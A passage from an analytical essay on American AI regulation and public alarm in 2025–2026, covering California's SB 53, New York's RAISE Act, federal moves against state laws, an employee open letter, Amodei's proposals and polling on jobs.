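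The House of Representatives passed a budget bill in May 2025 that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, and Congress offered no federal law in their place. Kraus notes that even Jared Polis, the Colorado governor who had signed the most ambitious state AI law of 2024, supported a moratorium. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general did not, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The vote shows that hardly any senators were willing to defend having no rules at all. They had several motives, including states' rights and the protection of children and musicians, so it doesn't show that all 99 feared a catastrophe.

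On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Gavin Newsom signed its successor, SB 53. The law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

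SB 53 would support the claim if Newsom had signed it because the federal safeguards were gone, but he might well have signed it even if he still trusted Washington. In his message vetoing SB 1047, he had accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing, and Congress had done nothing. But SB 53 was also a much milder bill. It does not ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models or require audits. Anthropic endorsed it without the doubts it had expressed about SB 1047, and the bill followed the advice of experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto.

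New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June. It would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to changes that removed that prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. This is one of the clearest cases of crowding out in the period, and it happened without anybody losing interest in the problem. California's weaker law gave Hochul a respectable alternative to the stronger bill, much as the nudge did in the climate experiments.

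After Congress refused to restrict state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, he signed "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The public had no strong attachment to regulation by the states in particular. When Annenberg asked early in 2026 who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and the rest were unsure. But people who want Washington to lead presumably want it to make rules, and most of them also thought it had made too few.

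### Alarm returns in 2026

By mid-2026 some insiders were more alarmed than in 2023, and they were asking for more. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. These signers could watch the automation happening at work, whereas most of the signatures that attracted notice in 2023 had come from professors and chief executives.

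Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. Government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let a leading company shape the rules to suit itself.

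That suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford to comply with expensive rules more easily than a small one. Still, Amodei was asking for powers that Biden's order had never contained, and in 2024 he had given SB 1047 only hesitant support.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that went much further, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than humans and systems that show certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected that it would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill has not become law. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call to shut AI development down was well outside what members of Congress would propose at the time, so the bill's introduction shows how far the range of acceptable positions had moved.

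The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities before the midterm elections of November 2026, according to Gallup polling reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026). Yet *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), written for Fox News, reported that in May 77 percent of registered voters had called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. As with the environment in the 1970s, voters could think the problem urgent without ranking it above living costs.

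Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale said AI had become a prominent issue and that candidates of both parties had campaigned on it, mainly over lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, doubted that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups had done badly. Politicians who had treated AI regulation as a subject for specialists now had reasons to care about it, but few of those reasons concerned the risk of extinction.

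### What brought the urgency back

For the public, jobs are the most likely cause. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27 percent of workers worried about technology making their job obsolete, up 7 points in a year. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of employed people worried about AI making their job obsolete fell from 24 percent in May 2023 to 21 percent in April 2025, then rose to 30 percent in March 2026. Policy changes had no visible effect on these fears. YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in February 2026, about the same as in September 2025, although between the two polls Trump had signed his order against state AI laws and the EU had proposed its delays.

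In message tests that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in October 2025, messages about jobs most increased people's willingness to sign a petition or contact a representative, followed by messages about children. But in their focus groups, people worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political issue and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. By contrast, residents can object to a data centre at a planning meeting, which may be why opposition to data centres grew faster than support for regulating AI in general.

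Faster progress also mattered, especially to insiders. The employees' letter and Amodei's proposals both concern AI that speeds up its own development. The public had a vaguer sense of this. In the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent said the pace was too fast, 19 percent about right and 2 percent too slow.

The loss of safeguards played a smaller part. It gave state legislators a better argument for acting and may have added to Democrats' distrust of federal regulation. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports the same partisan divide, with most Democrats and independents sceptical and Republicans split. But the campaigns of 2026 were about what AI was doing or might soon do, and restoring Executive Order 14110 was nobody's main demand.

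The rules in force did not prevent the revival of alarm. When the employees published their letter, SB 53 had applied for nearly seven months and the EU's duties on the most powerful new models for almost a year. Both bind companies more tightly than anything in effect in early 2024, when talk of catastrophe was supposedly fading because the problem looked handled. Anthropic had supported SB 53, and a year later its chief executive, Amodei, was asking for much more, so a modest law had not stopped him, at least, from wanting a strong one. The rules could still have reduced the alarm, since nobody can observe how strong it would have been without them. Many Americans had probably never heard of the rules, which would also explain why they did not calm people.

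### Too many changes at once

The revocation coincided with a new president, a famous Chinese AI model and a string of other orders. Over the next five months, the United States and Britain renamed their AI institutes, House Republicans tried to suspend state laws, and companies released much more capable models. YouGov asked its question about society four times from December 2024 to June 2025. At least six events could have contributed to the 13-point rise, and four readings are too few to separate their effects.

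The changes also went in opposite directions, with the federal government withdrawing its rules while California and the EU brought theirs into force. In 2026 a Californian would have had more protection from state law than Biden's order ever gave, but less from the federal government. It is not clear whether a Californian who followed the subject closely should have felt more or less reassured, and the theory doesn't predict which. Partisanship adds to the difficulty, since Democrats would probably have trusted Trump's government less on AI even if he had kept Biden's order unchanged.

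An experiment could have separated these causes. In February 2025, a pollster could have told a random half of respondents that the president had revoked the government's main AI safety order, and then asked everyone how worried they were. Everything else that happened that winter would have affected both halves equally. The evidence would have been stronger if the pollster had also run a similar experiment in November 2023, telling half of the respondents that Biden had just signed the order.
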